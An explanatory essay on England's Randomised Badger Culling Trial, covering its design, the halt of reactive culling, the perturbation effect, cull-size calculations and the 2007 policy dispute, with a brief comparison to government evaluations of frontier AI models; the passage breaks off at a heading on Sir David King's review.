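# How governments use or ignore costly field trials: the badger culling trial and its lessons for AI safety evaluations

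## Cattle tuberculosis, badgers and the case for a trial

The Randomised Badger Culling Trial was a field experiment that ran in England from 1998 to 2005 to test whether killing badgers reduces tuberculosis in cattle. It covered some 3,000 square kilometres, cost the British government just over £49 million, and was probably the largest field trial yet in the United Kingdom, according to the historian Angela Cassidy's *'Big science' in the field* (2015). Many people expected it to settle a dispute that was already more than twenty years old. The results were mixed, and farmers, campaigners and ministers have cited them for and against culling ever since. Governments now commission expensive official tests of what artificial intelligence models can do, with a similar hope that the results will settle disputes. The long history of the badger trial shows what can happen to such results once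 ministers receive them.

### The disease and how farmers live with it

Bovine tuberculosis is an infectious disease of cattle caused by *Mycobacterium bovis*, a close relative of the bacterium that causes most human tuberculosis. It can infect most mammals, including people. Before the Second World War, people in Britain caught it mainly from raw milk. *Bovine Tuberculosis in Cattle and Badgers*, the 1997 government review by Krebs, Anderson and colleagues that led to the trial, reports that at least 40% of cows in British dairy herds were infected in 1934, and that the disease killed about 2,000 people a year in the 1930s.

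Pasteurisation, the heating of milk to kill bacteria, cut off that route, and the slaughter of infected cattle prevented much of the remaining human infection. In 1995 laboratories traced only 32 of 3,200 human tuberculosis samples to *M. bovis*. Of those 32 patients, 29 were over fifty and had probably caught it decades earlier. Krebs and colleagues put a person's yearly risk at one in two million and called it negligible, though they wanted doctors to keep watching for cases. Advanced disease still makes cattle thin and unproductive, but few infected animals now live long enough to reach that stage. Much of the harm to farms today comes from the measures used to control the disease.

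Those measures start with a skin test. A vet injects an extract of *M. bovis* into the animal's skin, and next to it an extract of a related bacterium, to rule out a reaction to harmless microbes in the environment. Three days later the vet measures the swelling. An animal that responds more strongly to the *M. bovis* extract is called a "reactor". The test correctly clears more than 99% of healthy animals but detects only between 77% and 95% of infected ones. This matters for the badger question because an infection that the test missed can look, at the next test, like one that came from outside the herd.

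A single reactor causes a herd breakdown, the event that the trial would later count. Under the government's current guidance for farmers, *Bovine TB*, the herd loses its official disease-free status, and no animal may enter or leave the farm without a licence. Reactors are slaughtered, and the farmer receives the average market price for them. Their milk may not enter the human food chain, and milk from the rest of the herd must be heat-treated first. According to the advice site TB Hub, the herd must then pass a series of further skin tests before the restrictions end. Herds are routinely tested every six months in the worst-affected part of England and every four years in the safest part.

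Bovine TB hardly affects people, but cattle are tested and slaughtered for it on a large scale. The *England Bovine Tuberculosis (TB) Quarterly Overview* (2026), from the environment and farming ministry Defra, records 7.1 million cattle tests, 1,979 new breakdowns and 19,579 slaughtered cattle in the year to March 2026. The government aims to eradicate the disease in England by 2038 without badger culling, according to FarmingUK's *New bovine TB strategy adopted as 20,000 cattle slaughtered in a year* (2026).

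### Why badgers came under suspicion

Officials had expected to eliminate cattle tuberculosis much sooner. Compulsory testing and slaughter began in 1950, and by 1960 the share of herds with new cases each year had fallen to about one in fifty. It kept falling nearly everywhere except south-west England. In 1971 someone found a dead badger on a Gloucestershire farm with persistent outbreaks, and vets from the agriculture ministry (MAFF, which became part of Defra in 2001) linked tuberculosis in badgers to the disease in cattle.

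It was reasonable to suspect that badgers were infecting cattle. Badgers forage for earthworms on the pasture where cattle graze, and leave urine, faeces and sputum there. When the ministry sampled wildlife, it found the infection in about 4% of badgers and roughly 1% of foxes, rats, moles and deer. However, the badgers were carcasses sent in by members of the public, and nobody knew how well they represented other badgers. Experiments had also shown that infected badgers can infect cattle kept close to them.

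None of this established how often badgers infect cattle on farms. If badgers and cattle in one district both have the disease, badgers may have given it to cattle, cattle may have given it to badgers, or both may have caught it from something else. Krebs and colleagues thought the first explanation most likely and called the evidence as a whole compelling, though they conceded that most of it was indirect. Jeff Rooker, the junior agriculture minister, used the word "circumstantial" in Parliament in June 1997, according to Hansard (1997), the official record.

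### Two decades of culling with nothing to compare

Parliament protected badgers by law in 1973 but let ministers license their killing to prevent disease. At first, farmers shot them. Ministry staff took over in 1975, and the method changed every few years, usually after a review. Krebs and colleagues reproduced figures published by Wilesmith and colleagues in 1993 on how long it took under each policy for a fifth of the herds to suffer another breakdown.

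| Policy | Years | What the ministry's staff did | Years until a fifth of herds broke down again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before gassing | 1966–1973 | No official culling | 2 |
| Gassing | 1975–1982 | Pumped cyanide gas into setts (burrows) around the farm | 6.6 |
| Clean ring | 1982–1986 | Trapped and shot infected badger groups, moving outwards until they met a ring of healthy ones | 4.3 |
| Interim policy | 1986–1997 | Trapped and shot badgers on the breakdown farm only | 2 (for 1986–1991) |

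This comparison seems to favour gassing. The yearly share of south-western herds with breakdowns also fell during the gassing years, from 1.65% in 1975 to 0.4% in 1979. But the risk of importing infected cattle from Ireland dropped in 1976, and although most Irish cattle went elsewhere in Britain, nobody could say how much of the fall was due to each cause. The rise in breakdowns under the interim policy is also hard to interpret. The policy may have been useless or even harmful, since killing part of a badger group may set the survivors roaming and spread the infection (biologists call this perturbation). But breakdowns might have risen faster without the policy. From 1975, apart from a pause of about a year during one review, the ministry culled in almost every place where the disease was common, so there were no unculled areas to compare with the culled ones over the same years.

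Woodchester Park, a research site in Gloucestershire, was an accidental exception, because nobody had culled there since 1979. From 1986 to 1996, herds there broke down at a rate of 5.6% a year, against 3.1% in the surrounding land under the interim policy. The gap is weak evidence for culling, because the sample was so small that chance could explain it and because a park with unusually well-studied badgers may not resemble ordinary farmland.

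In 1994 the ministry began its own trial, comparing the interim policy with a new method that used a blood test to identify infected badgers for killing. The test found only 41% of them. Both arms of the trial involved culling, so it couldn't measure the effect of culling itself. It also had a good chance of detecting a benefit from the new method only if that method at least halved the breakdown rate over five years. The ministry suspended the trial after about eighteen months.

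This period also saw a smaller failure of a kind that recurs in other fields. The 1986 review behind the interim policy, led by Professor Dunnet, included a trigger, a rule set in advance about which result leads to which action. The government was to look at the policy again if the share of herds with breakdowns averaged more than 1.45% over three years, or 1.25% over five. Dunnet's group did not make clear which area the percentages referred to. Krebs and colleagues concluded that the numbers do not appear to have had any practical effect.

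### The Krebs review and its promise

In July 1996 the agriculture secretary, Douglas Hogg, announced the third review since 1980. Cattle cases were rising, the ministry was dealing with the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis, and an election was approaching. John Krebs, a zoologist, led the review group, which included epidemiologists and a statistician. It reported in 1997, after Labour had come to power.

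Their main finding about twenty years of policy was that nobody could rank the methods, or compare any of them with doing nothing, because there had been no proper experiment. They proposed a trial in at least thirty areas, each ten kilometres by ten, in places where the disease kept coming back. A third of the areas would get proactive culling, the repeated killing of badgers across the whole area whether or not its herds were infected. Another third would get reactive culling, local killing after a herd breakdown. The remaining third would have no culling. An independent expert group would run the trial, and culling would stop in the rest of the country.

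This is a randomised controlled trial. "Controlled" means that some areas go without the treatment, for comparison. "Randomised" means that chance decides which areas those are. If officials chose, they might cull in the worst districts. The culled areas would then look bad because they had more disease to begin with, or good because the disease declined on its own. A random draw makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody has thought to measure.

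Chance still affects the result, so trials report a confidence interval along with the estimate. Suppose herds in unculled areas have 100 breakdowns and the same number of herds in culled areas have 80. The best estimate is that culling cuts breakdowns by 20%, but chance alone could produce a gap of that size. A 95% confidence interval is calculated so that, if the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Here, if breakdowns are independent, the interval runs from a cut of about 40% to a rise of about 7%. With 1,000 breakdowns against 800, the best estimate is still a 20% cut, but the interval narrows to a cut of between 12% and 27%. Real breakdowns come in clusters, which widens the interval. This is why the trial needed thirty areas and five years, which Krebs and colleagues calculated would very probably be enough to detect a drop of 20%.

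Krebs and colleagues compared their proposal with the trials that doctors require before they prescribe a new drug widely, where one group of patients gets the drug and another a placebo. They cautioned that culling could reduce tuberculosis and still not be worth the money, just as a drug can work and still be a poor choice because of its price and side effects. Later debate often overlooked this caution. The comparison is imperfect because badgers cross the boundaries between areas, whereas a drug stays inside the patient who takes it. Krebs and colleagues knew this and asked for large areas, with natural barriers between them where possible.

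They were much less guarded about what the trial would deliver. They wrote that it would provide "unambiguous evidence on the role of the badger in cattle TB" and the figures needed to weigh costs against benefits, and they told farmers to expect definitive answers. That was a lot to promise from one experiment with wild animals on other people's land. The government agreed at once to stop other culling and favoured the trial, subject to its cost and legal implications, according to a note in the journal *Animal Welfare*, *The Krebs report on TB in badgers and cattle* (1998). Early that year, ministers appointed the Independent Scientific Group to design and oversee the trial.

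### Tests of AI models, and what officials do with research

A frontier-model evaluation is a structured test of one of the most capable AI models for abilities or tendencies that bear on safety. In 2023 Britain set up a government body to run these evaluations, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). *Our First Year*, by its then director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, describes three kinds of work: automated question sets, attempts by specialists to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and studies that measure whether people with access to a model do better at a potentially harmful task. It likens these studies to randomised controlled trials.

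The tests resemble the badger trial in more than method. They are official, they had taken thousands of hours to build by the end of the first year, and they were introduced during an existing argument about whether such models are dangerous and what governments should do. Ilott and Leung write, "Let's introduce empiricism into debates about AI safety," and they want governments to have an empirical basis for deciding whether to step in. They promise less than Krebs and colleagues did. They say that the tests do not certify a model as safe and that the institute cannot publish all its results because some contain sensitive material.

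Whether any such result changes a policy depends partly on what one means by using research. Carol Weiss, an American scholar of public policy, studied this question in the 1970s. Her 1979 paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, set out seven ways of understanding research use, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary, and later writers usually reduce them to three.

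Scholars call it instrumental use when officials have a question, a study answers it, and they act on the answer. Krebs and colleagues had this in mind, as do most people who pay for trials. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, argue that instrumental use gets too much attention. Research may also change how officials understand a problem without settling what they should do. Weiss called this the enlightenment function and thought it was more common than instrumental use. Carrie Conaway, in the education magazine *Kappan*, quotes her as saying that officials turn to research mainly "to orient themselves to problems".

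The third use of research is to justify a decision the government has already made for reasons unrelated to the findings. Similarly, a government can cite research in progress as a reason not to act yet. Nobody in 1997 may have had that motive, but a five-year trial lets a minister wait five years before choosing between the interests of farmers and the protection of badgers.

Mixed results are the easiest to use as justification because they permit selective citation, in which people quote the part of a finding that supports their position and omit the parts or conditions that don't. In the invented trial above, with 100 breakdowns against 80, a supporter of culling can say that it cut breakdowns by a fifth, while an opponent can say that the data are compatible with no effect. Both statements are accurate, but a listener who hears only one will be misled. The Krebs review can also be cited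 selectively, since it contains both a strong statement that badgers infect cattle and a plain admission that nobody knew whether culling them worked.

Godfray, Donnelly and colleagues (2013) tried to set out the agreed facts about the disease in neutral terms in *A restatement of the natural science evidence base relevant to the control*. They observed that different sides were using the same evidence to support different arguments. They thought the science was largely agreed and the dispute was over what to do about it. A farmer under restrictions and someone who objects to killing wild animals can accept every number in a trial and still want opposite policies, because they weigh the harms differently. More precise numbers do not remove that disagreement, and the badger trial's numbers were less precise than its sponsors had hoped.

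## How the badger trial was run and what it found

The Independent Scientific Group had to turn the Krebs proposal into a trial that ministry staff could run on other people's farms. John Bourne, a vet and professor of animal health, chaired the group. Cassidy writes that the other original members were three statisticians, an immunologist and a mammal ecologist, and that an agricultural economist joined some months later.

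### Thirty areas and three treatments

The group kept to the thirty areas of the Krebs plan, but made them roughly circular and sorted them into ten matched sets of three, called triplets. After staff had surveyed the badgers in every area of a triplet, a random draw assigned one area to proactive culling, one to reactive culling and one to no culling. In only one triplet, security concerns dictated the allocation instead, according to *Impacts of widespread badger culling on cattle tuberculosis* (Donnelly, Wei and colleagues, 2007).

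Some officials opposed the random draw. They thought they could predict which areas activists would leave alone. A member of the group recalls in the Royal Statistical Society's *Infectious disease and cattle health* that to some people "randomisation seemed perverse".

The main outcome was the number of confirmed herd breakdowns, in which vets found tuberculous lesions in a slaughtered animal or a laboratory grew *M. bovis* from it. Vets tested the herds in the trial areas every year. The group calculated that it would have a 90% chance of detecting a 20% cut in breakdowns once the unculled areas had produced 385 of them. It expected reliable estimates after 50 "triplet-years", the equivalent of ten triplets observed for five years.

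The culling method was a compromise. Krebs and colleagues had assumed that staff would use snares and remove whole badger groups. For welfare reasons, staff instead caught badgers in cage traps and shot them, and they paused culling from February to April each year, when young cubs still depend on their mothers. Bourne, Donnelly and colleagues (2005), in *Bovine Tuberculosis*, reported that 88% of trapped badgers had no detectable injury from the trap. They estimated that fewer than 20 cubs starved each year, whereas welfare groups had predicted more than 2,000 deaths.

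The welfare rules made the culling less thorough, because cages are bulky and easy to tamper with, and some badgers never enter one. Landowners could also refuse trapping. Staff had no permission to trap on 30% of the land in the proactive areas, and on half of the land in the worst area, although they set traps around the edges of that land to catch the badgers living on it. Proactive culling removed about 70% of badgers, according to the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Fourth Report* of 2008.

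If culling had removed nearly all the badgers and cattle disease had not changed, the trial would have shown that badgers were not responsible for it. With perhaps a third of the badgers still alive, the same result would mean very little. *Independent Scientific Review of the Randomised Badger Culling Trial* (Godfray, Curnow and colleagues, 2004), which Defra commissioned halfway through the trial, explained that the trial could put a lower limit on how much badgers contributed to cattle disease and measure the effect of one kind of culling. It could not prove badgers harmless, and a disappointing result would not show that other kinds of culling fail. By then, the trial could no longer provide the "unambiguous evidence" that Krebs and colleagues had promised.

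### Hiding the results

Farmers knew whether anyone was trapping badgers on their land, so the group could not conceal the treatments and concealed the outcome data instead. Only the government analyst who compiled the breakdown figures, two statisticians in the group and an independent auditor saw them, according to the ecologist Rosie Woodroffe, another member (Woodroffe, in *Culling badgers to control cattle tuberculosis*). The group feared that farmers would withdraw or kill badgers illegally in response to a trend in a small early sample, which more data might erase.

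The statisticians analysed the data about every six months, and were to tell the other members and ministers only if they found a statistically significant result. Each extra analysis raises the chance of a false alarm. If a treatment does nothing, a single test at the usual threshold gives a false alarm one time in twenty, while four equally spaced tests on accumulating data give at least one about one time in eight.

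Drug trials deal with this through a stopping rule, which fixes in advance how strong an interim result must be to end the trial early. The group had no such rule. Godfray and colleagues suspected that the group thought one unnecessary in a study of fixed length meant to estimate an effect, and they found that defensible at the time. Without one, the trial specified when to tell ministers about a result but not what anyone should do next.

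### Activists, foot-and-mouth disease and long delays

The ministry lacked the trained staff to start all ten triplets at once, so it added them one by one, the first in late 1998 and the last in December 2002. Opponents of culling destroyed traps, released badgers and harassed field staff. Cassidy recounts that interference had halted work in one triplet by 2001.

After foot-and-mouth disease reached British livestock, the ministry suspended the trial from March to December 2001, sent its field staff to fight the epidemic and largely stopped testing cattle for tuberculosis. When testing resumed, recorded infection in cattle was sharply higher. Donnelly and Nouvellet (2013) note in *The Contribution of Badgers to Confirmed Tuberculosis in Cattle* that infection in badgers had risen too, which suggests that infected cattle left on farms had been passing the disease to badgers.

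Delays were worst in the reactive areas. Staff were meant to cull as soon as possible after a breakdown, but the median wait was 662 days in 2000 and 434 days in 2001. In one triplet they killed no badgers reactively in 2001 or 2002. As a result, for much of the time it ran, the reactive arm hardly tested a prompt response to disease.

By the end, staff had killed 10,979 badgers in the two culling treatments. In 2004 the trial was running about two years late and costing around £7 million a year.

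### The halt of November 2003

In October 2003 the group's statisticians ran the fourth interim analysis, on data up to the end of August. It covered 26.5 triplet-years, just over half the planned total. The reactive areas had 27% more breakdowns than the unculled areas, although everybody had expected reactive culling to reduce breakdowns or, at worst, make no difference. The statisticians rewrote their code from scratch to check for mistakes, got the same answer, and took it to the rest of the group.

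On 29 October the group wrote to Ben Bradshaw, the junior minister, that the increase in breakdowns "could be as small as 4.3% or as large as 53%". All nine triplets in which reactive culling had begun showed more breakdowns than expected. The group thought the largest figures implausible but said that even a 10% increase would be a major concern if it persisted.

The group recommended continuing reactive culling until the usual winter stop at the end of January, keeping the figures unpublished until then, and afterwards ending reactive culling for good because it was "not a viable base for a future policy option". According to the Royal Statistical Society, this plan would add six months of data with only six more weeks of trapping. The group also told ministers that the extra data were unlikely to change the result much.

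On 4 November, six days after hearing the result, Bradshaw and Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, published it and immediately suspended reactive culling. Staff collected traps that had not yet caught a badger.

Both the advice and the decision ended reactive culling, so the dispute was only about publicity and a difference of about three months in timing. Besides the estimate, ministers had to consider that killing a protected animal needed a legal justification, and that farmers might hold the government liable for breakdowns in areas where it knowingly continued culling. Defra also feared that landowners would pull out of the proactive areas if the trial fell into disrepute. The group later supported the decision. This is a rare case in this history of a result leading almost directly to official action, but the action was only to stop something, and delay would have been hard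 to defend.

Godfray and colleagues sympathized with the ministers and doubted that culling until January would have changed the estimate much. But they argued that, on narrow scientific grounds, reactive culling had ended too soon for anyone to judge it as a policy, because its benefits might take years to build up and only three triplets had experienced it for more than fifteen months. That criticism applies almost as much to the group's own advice as to the ministers' decision.

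The reviewers also objected to how the number was presented to the public. Defra's press release gave the 27% with no interval. A question-and-answer sheet on the ministry's website gave an interval of 4% to 53%, in brackets, but the reviewers thought even that was too narrow. The calculation assumed that breakdowns were independent, though the figures varied between areas more than independence allows. A standard correction widens the interval by a factor of 1.37, so that it runs from a 2% decrease to a 65% increase.

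The group's disclosure rule depended on statistical significance, which the result reached with the narrower confidence interval and just missed with the wider one. The reviewers advised officials to describe the increase as "nearly significant", and to have the chief scientific adviser arrange a review of such findings before they reached a minister. In this case, Defra's own experts had no time to comment before ministers acted.

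### Whether reactive culling did harm

Many officials did not believe the result. The ministry had culled in much the same way for decades, and one senior adviser complained to Woodroffe that policy could rest on "a sound veterinary opinion, or just on statistics". Officials also had more specific doubts, some of them reasonable.

The strongest objection to the finding that reactive culling increased TB breakdowns was that too little time had passed. Culling must first disturb the badgers, which must then infect cattle. The infection must develop far enough for the skin test to detect it, and a vet must come and do the test. Staff had killed 1,560 badgers in the reactive areas by the end of August 2003, more than half of them in the preceding eight months. Three of the nine triplets had no reactive culling before 2003, and in one of those it had started six days before the data closed. Three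 government vets and an ecologist at a Defra laboratory thought it highly unlikely that the effect could have shown up so soon. Godfray and colleagues agreed, adding that the increase did not seem larger in the triplets that had run longest, as it should have been if culling were the cause. They concluded that nobody should yet treat the result as evidence of perturbation, but also that reactive culling had almost certainly not produced a quick cut in breakdowns of 20% or more.

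Other officials suspected that farmers in the unculled areas had been killing badgers themselves, more effectively than the ministry, but surveys found that signs of badger activity fell in the culled areas and not in the unculled ones. Vets may have tested more often in the reactive areas and so found more disease, but the group told the reviewers that testing rates did not differ. The random draw might also have put the worst districts in the reactive group, but the statistical analysis had already adjusted for each area's earlier breakdowns. Woodroffe also reports that the excess disappeared after reactive culling stopped; if the districts had been the cause, it would have continued.

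Later research compared individual herds. Vial and Donnelly, in *Localized reactive badger culling increases risk of bovine tuberculosis*, studied 1,208 herds and found more evidence of harm. Bielby, Vial and colleagues (2016), in *Localised Badger Culling Increases Risk of Herd Breakdown*, matched 221 pairs of herds and linked reactive culling to higher risk one to five kilometres away, though not on the culled land. This is roughly what one would expect if disturbed badgers carried infection outwards. However, neither study was randomised. Reactive culls take place where cattle are already infected, so nearby herds may have been at greater risk anyway. Donnelly worked on both studies and Woodroffe on the second, so neither was independent of the group.

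After further analysing data to August 2004, Bourne and colleagues called the evidence of harm "substantial, but not overwhelming". That still seems about right for the randomised comparison alone. The later work makes it more likely that reactive culling, as the ministry practised it, did harm, and nothing since has suggested that it did any good.

### Proactive culling: less disease inside, more outside

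The proactive culls continued. Godfray and colleagues, who had seen the interim figures in confidence, recommended in March 2004 that ministers see them too, because of the delays and the urgency of the disease. But according to Woodroffe, the results stayed secret until just before the last scheduled cull, in 2005. Meanwhile, distrust grew at Defra, and the view spread there that the trial would never produce anything useful.

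The group published its first results on proactive culling in *Nature* in 2006. Herds inside the culled areas had 19% fewer breakdowns than herds in the matched unculled areas, but herds on unculled land up to 2 km outside the culled areas had 29% more. Woodroffe writes that the group had not expected this increase at all. The Scientist's *Cattle not helped by UK badger cull* gives both percentages, but its headline leaves out the reduction, an early example of how public debate would treat the two findings. Defra opened a public consultation on culling the day the results came out.

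With data up to a year after the last culls, 55.8 triplet-years in all, Donnelly, Wei and colleagues revised the estimates in 2007. Breakdowns were 23.2% lower inside, with a 95% interval from 12.4% to 32.7% lower. On neighbouring land they were 24.5% higher, with an interval from 0.6% lower to 56% higher. The benefit was consistent across all ten pairs of areas and hard to attribute to chance. The harm was similar in size but much less certain, and its interval just included zero. (Statisticians reopened both estimates in 2024, when Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2024), in *Absence of effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle*, disputed the benefit and Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2024), in *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses*, defended the finding of harm nearby.)

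To turn percentages into numbers of breakdowns, Donnelly and colleagues imagined ten circular culls of 100 km² each, with 1.25 herds per square kilometre. Each circle holds 125 herds and the 2 km ring around it holds 104. If 8 in every 100 herds would break down each year without culling, both inside the circles and in the rings, then five years of culling prevents 116 breakdowns inside the ten circles (10 × 125 × 0.08 × 5 × 0.232) and causes 102 in the rings (10 × 104 × 0.08 × 5 × 0.245). The net reduction is 14 breakdowns across all ten areas.

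The net gain of 14 prevented breakdowns is sensitive to the assumptions and data behind it. The trial areas were placed where disease was worst, so neighbouring land probably had a lower rate to begin with, which would make the harm smaller and the net gain larger. But a second analysis, using a different database of farm locations, gave 17.4% fewer breakdowns inside the trial areas and 35.3% more outside. By the same calculation, that would mean 87 breakdowns prevented and 147 caused, a net loss of 60. The second database missed some farms on neighbouring land, so the first is the better guide there. Still, the net effect changes sign with the choice of database, so basing a policy on it would require great care.

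The effects also seemed to change over time. Between the first and second culls, breakdowns were only 7% lower inside and 47% higher outside, though both figures were very uncertain. From the second cull onwards, they were 27% lower inside and 20% higher outside. The estimated net effect was harmful in the first year and, in every version of the analysis, beneficial after the fourth and later culls. The trends behind that estimate were not statistically significant, but they suggest that a cull that stops early may leave a district worse off than no cull.

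### Perturbation

The disruption of badger territories can explain all these results, including the harm from reactive culling. Undisturbed badgers in dense populations live in small, stable territories, and infection stays clustered in particular groups, so most herds meet few infectious badgers. Killing some of the badgers breaks up the territories. The survivors roam further, mix with more badgers and visit more farms, and a larger share of them become infected. Each survivor therefore poses a greater risk to cattle.

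The effect of culling on cattle depends on how many badgers remain. Deep inside a proactive area, repeated culls removed so many badgers that their contact with cattle fell despite the disruption. In a reactive area, or on the land just outside a proactive one, badger numbers dropped only a little, but the disruption still occurred. Cattle disease therefore does not fall steadily as badger numbers fall, and a light cull can leave cattle worse off than no cull.

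Direct evidence supports much of this explanation. Field studies during the trial found that badgers ranged more widely after culling, both in the culled areas and on the land just outside. As proactive culls continued, infection among badgers rose where badgers from surrounding land could move in, but not where coast, large rivers or motorways formed much of the boundary. The timing also fits, since badgers change their movements within days or weeks of a disturbance and the harm to neighbouring herds seemed worst straight after the first cull.

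The evidence linking badger movement to cattle breakdowns is weaker. If roaming badgers cause the extra breakdowns, natural barriers should reduce them, but Donnelly and colleagues found no sign that barriers altered the effect on cattle inside or outside the culling areas. This was a weak test, because only two proactive areas had barriers along more than a fifth of their boundary. Nobody tracked badger activity on neighbouring land from one cull to the next. Donnelly and colleagues speculate that the harm there faded because repeated culls left few badgers to move in.

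Biologists had known about perturbation for years before the trial, but the government had no plan for a result in which culling increased disease. The Royal Statistical Society concludes that the group should have pressed officials at the outset to work out what they would do under every possible result, including harm, and should have monitored badger movements from the beginning. Movement data in 2003 would have given the sceptical vets better evidence to debate than timing.

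The trial left uncertain how much badgers contributed to the epidemic. Donnelly and Nouvellet fitted a model to pre-cull disease rates in cattle and badgers and estimated that badgers accounted for 52% of confirmed breakdowns, with an interval from 9% to 100%. In the same model, only about 6% of infections in herds came directly from badgers. The rest of the badgers' share came from cattle that passed the infection on to other herds.

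### Why the size of a cull matters

The harm happens in a ring around the cull, and the ring's area grows more slowly than the culled area as the cull gets larger. A circular cull of radius *r* km covers π*r*² km², and the 2 km ring around it covers π(*r* + 2)² − π*r*² = π(4*r* + 4) km². For the trial's areas of 100 km², *r* is 5.64 km and the ring covers just under 83.5 km². Doubling the radius quadruples the culled area but does not quite double the ring's area.

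With equal herd density and equal disease rates inside and outside, the benefit and the harm balance when

0.23 × *r*² = 0.25 × (4*r* + 4).

The balance point is a radius of about 5.2 km, or an area of about 84 km². The unrounded estimates, 23.2% and 24.5%, give 80 km², which was the group's own figure, according to the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. The 2006 estimates of 19% and 29% put the balance point at about 153 km², about 50% larger than any area in the trial.

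At the balance point, a cull is as likely to do harm as good. Being confident of a benefit requires allowing for the uncertainty in both estimates, and the estimate for the ring is much less precise. The table combines the 2007 figures for culls of different sizes, using the same assumptions and treating the errors in the two estimates as independent.

| Culled area | Ring | Net change in breakdowns, cull and ring together | 95% interval |
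|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km² | 63 km² | 3% more | 13% fewer to 20% more |
| 80 km² | 76 km² | none | 15% fewer to 15% more |
| 100 km² | 83 km² | 1.5% fewer | 15% fewer to 12% more |
| 265 km² | 128 km² | 8% fewer | 19% fewer to 4% more |
| 455 km² | 164 km² | 11% fewer | 21% fewer to no change |

Culling over a larger area raises the expected benefit. It also narrows the confidence interval, because the poorly measured ring around the area counts for less. The interval only just excludes harm at 455 km², the size the group gave for 95% confidence of a benefit.

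The figures above assume that the benefit is the same everywhere inside the cull. The group also calculated smaller thresholds by assuming that the benefit grows with distance from the boundary. It appeared to do so in the trial, presumably because badgers kept moving back in near the edge. A large cull has more land far from any edge, so its average benefit should be greater than in a trial area. On this assumption the balance point falls to about 70 km², and 265 km² is enough for 95% confidence. The evidence for the assumption is suggestive at best. If distance made no difference, a trend that strong would still turn up by chance about one time in twelve.

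The choice between 265 and 455 km² therefore depends on how far to trust that trend. The trial could not settle that question because it had no areas much larger than 100 km². In written evidence printed in the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Minutes of Evidence*, the group said that any such extrapolation "requires untestable assumptions". It was confident only that 100 km² was too small to be sure of an overall benefit.

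## 2007 to 2008: two scientific reports on the same data and a decision not to cull

The Independent Scientific Group published its final report on 18 June 2007. Its members wrote in the body of the report that killing badgers was "unlikely to contribute positively" to controlling tuberculosis in cattle. Bourne was firmer in his overview at the front, writing that culling "cannot meaningfully contribute to the future control of cattle TB in Britain". In October the government published a second report, in which its chief scientific adviser, Sir David King, used the same data and recommended culling. Cassidy observes that from then on each side of the argument had its own scientists to cite.

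### The group's case against culling

Ten culls of 100 km² would prevent 14 breakdowns over five years, after subtracting the extra ones on neighbouring land. That is fewer than three a year across 1,000 km², and the group concluded that culling would cost far more than this benefit was worth. According to the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, culls of 265 or 455 km², the sizes at which the group could be confident of some benefit, would probably not pay for themselves either. Most of what is known about these months comes from the committee's inquiry.

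The group considered licensing farmers to cull, because they could do it more cheaply than ministry staff. Snaring was by far the cheapest method the group costed, but it would have had to cut cattle disease ten times as effectively as the trial's culling did to come close to justifying the expense.

The group advised against culling mainly because it doubted that anyone could carry out a cull that worked. The trade press emphasised cost, as in Farmers Weekly's *Badger cull not cost effective and would make no worthy contribution*, but Bourne, Donnelly and colleagues (2007) told MPs in *Response to Questions from the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Select Committee* that their advice would have been the same without the economics. Cullers would have to cover a large area, work all of it at about the same time and come back for several years. The trial's trained staff had done this in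 only ten areas of 100 km², and Defra was no longer keeping that unit. The trial evidence suggested that a cull that was patchy, staggered or abandoned early would increase cattle disease and help it spread to new places.

The group also did not think killing a larger share of the badgers would help much, because badgers from outside would move into the emptied land unless the coast or some other barrier stopped them.

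The group recommended concentrating on cattle instead. It estimated from the results deep inside the proactive areas that badgers were responsible for 30–40% of breakdowns, and it was confident that strict cattle controls alone could reverse the epidemic. It recommended using a blood test alongside the skin test, testing every herd in high-risk areas each year, and possibly restricting cattle movements from high-risk to low-risk farms. Its case for these measures was weaker than its case against culling. It had costed culling but not the cattle measures, and Defra still had not costed them six months later. Many vets also thought badgers were responsible for nearer 70% of breakdowns in the worst areas.

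Jeff Rooker, by now Lord Rooker and again a minister responsible for animal health, complained in the *Farmers Guardian* that the group had gone into practical and financial matters that nobody had asked it to consider. Bourne replied that Rooker himself had appointed an economist to the group after the group discussed cost-effectiveness with the ministry. Rooker also objected that ten years of work had not shown how badgers infect cattle, which was "not a lot of bloody help to us". Bourne answered that finding the route of infection had never been a specific objective of the trial. He was right, but Krebs and colleagues had promised so much in 1997 that it was understandable for a minister to expect more.

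### A surprise in June

The group said ministers had known its view for a year. At meetings between April 2006 and February 2007, it told them that cattle controls would probably achieve more than culling, that reactive culling made things worse, and that even proactive culls of 300 km² would bring only modest gains. On 23 May 2007 it sent ministers a nearly final draft of its report. Bourne wrote to the junior minister the same day, concluding that culling was "unlikely to meaningfully contribute" to control.

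Eleven days later the *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Miliband will allow badger culling again". The newspaper reported that David Miliband, the environment secretary, had written to Cabinet colleagues that the group's results showed that large, efficient culls "could be beneficial if sustained for a number of years". This matched the group's estimates but left out its judgement that nobody was likely to manage such a cull. If the newspaper quoted the letter fairly, Miliband cited the report selectively before the public had seen it.

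The National Farmers' Union (NFU) had picked up the same message in its own talks with Defra. When the report came out against culling, NFU representatives suggested that someone had slanted the conclusions at the last moment. The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Examination of Witnesses* (2007) records that Bourne told the committee this was "utterly absurd" and offered it papers that civil servants had told him to withhold.

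Rooker said that ministers had seen a draft but not a full copy, and that Bourne's letter and radio interview were stronger than they had been led to expect. He had a small point, since "unlikely to" in May had become "cannot" in the overview, which ministers first saw on 15 June. But that change doesn't explain how anyone who had read the May letter came to expect support for a cull. More likely, people in government who already favoured culling noticed the finding about large areas and largely ignored the advice that came with it. Cassidy describes newspaper reports, going back to 2005, that Tony Blair's government was preparing to cull, and correspondence published in 2015 suggests that Blair was in favour.

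### Sir David King's review

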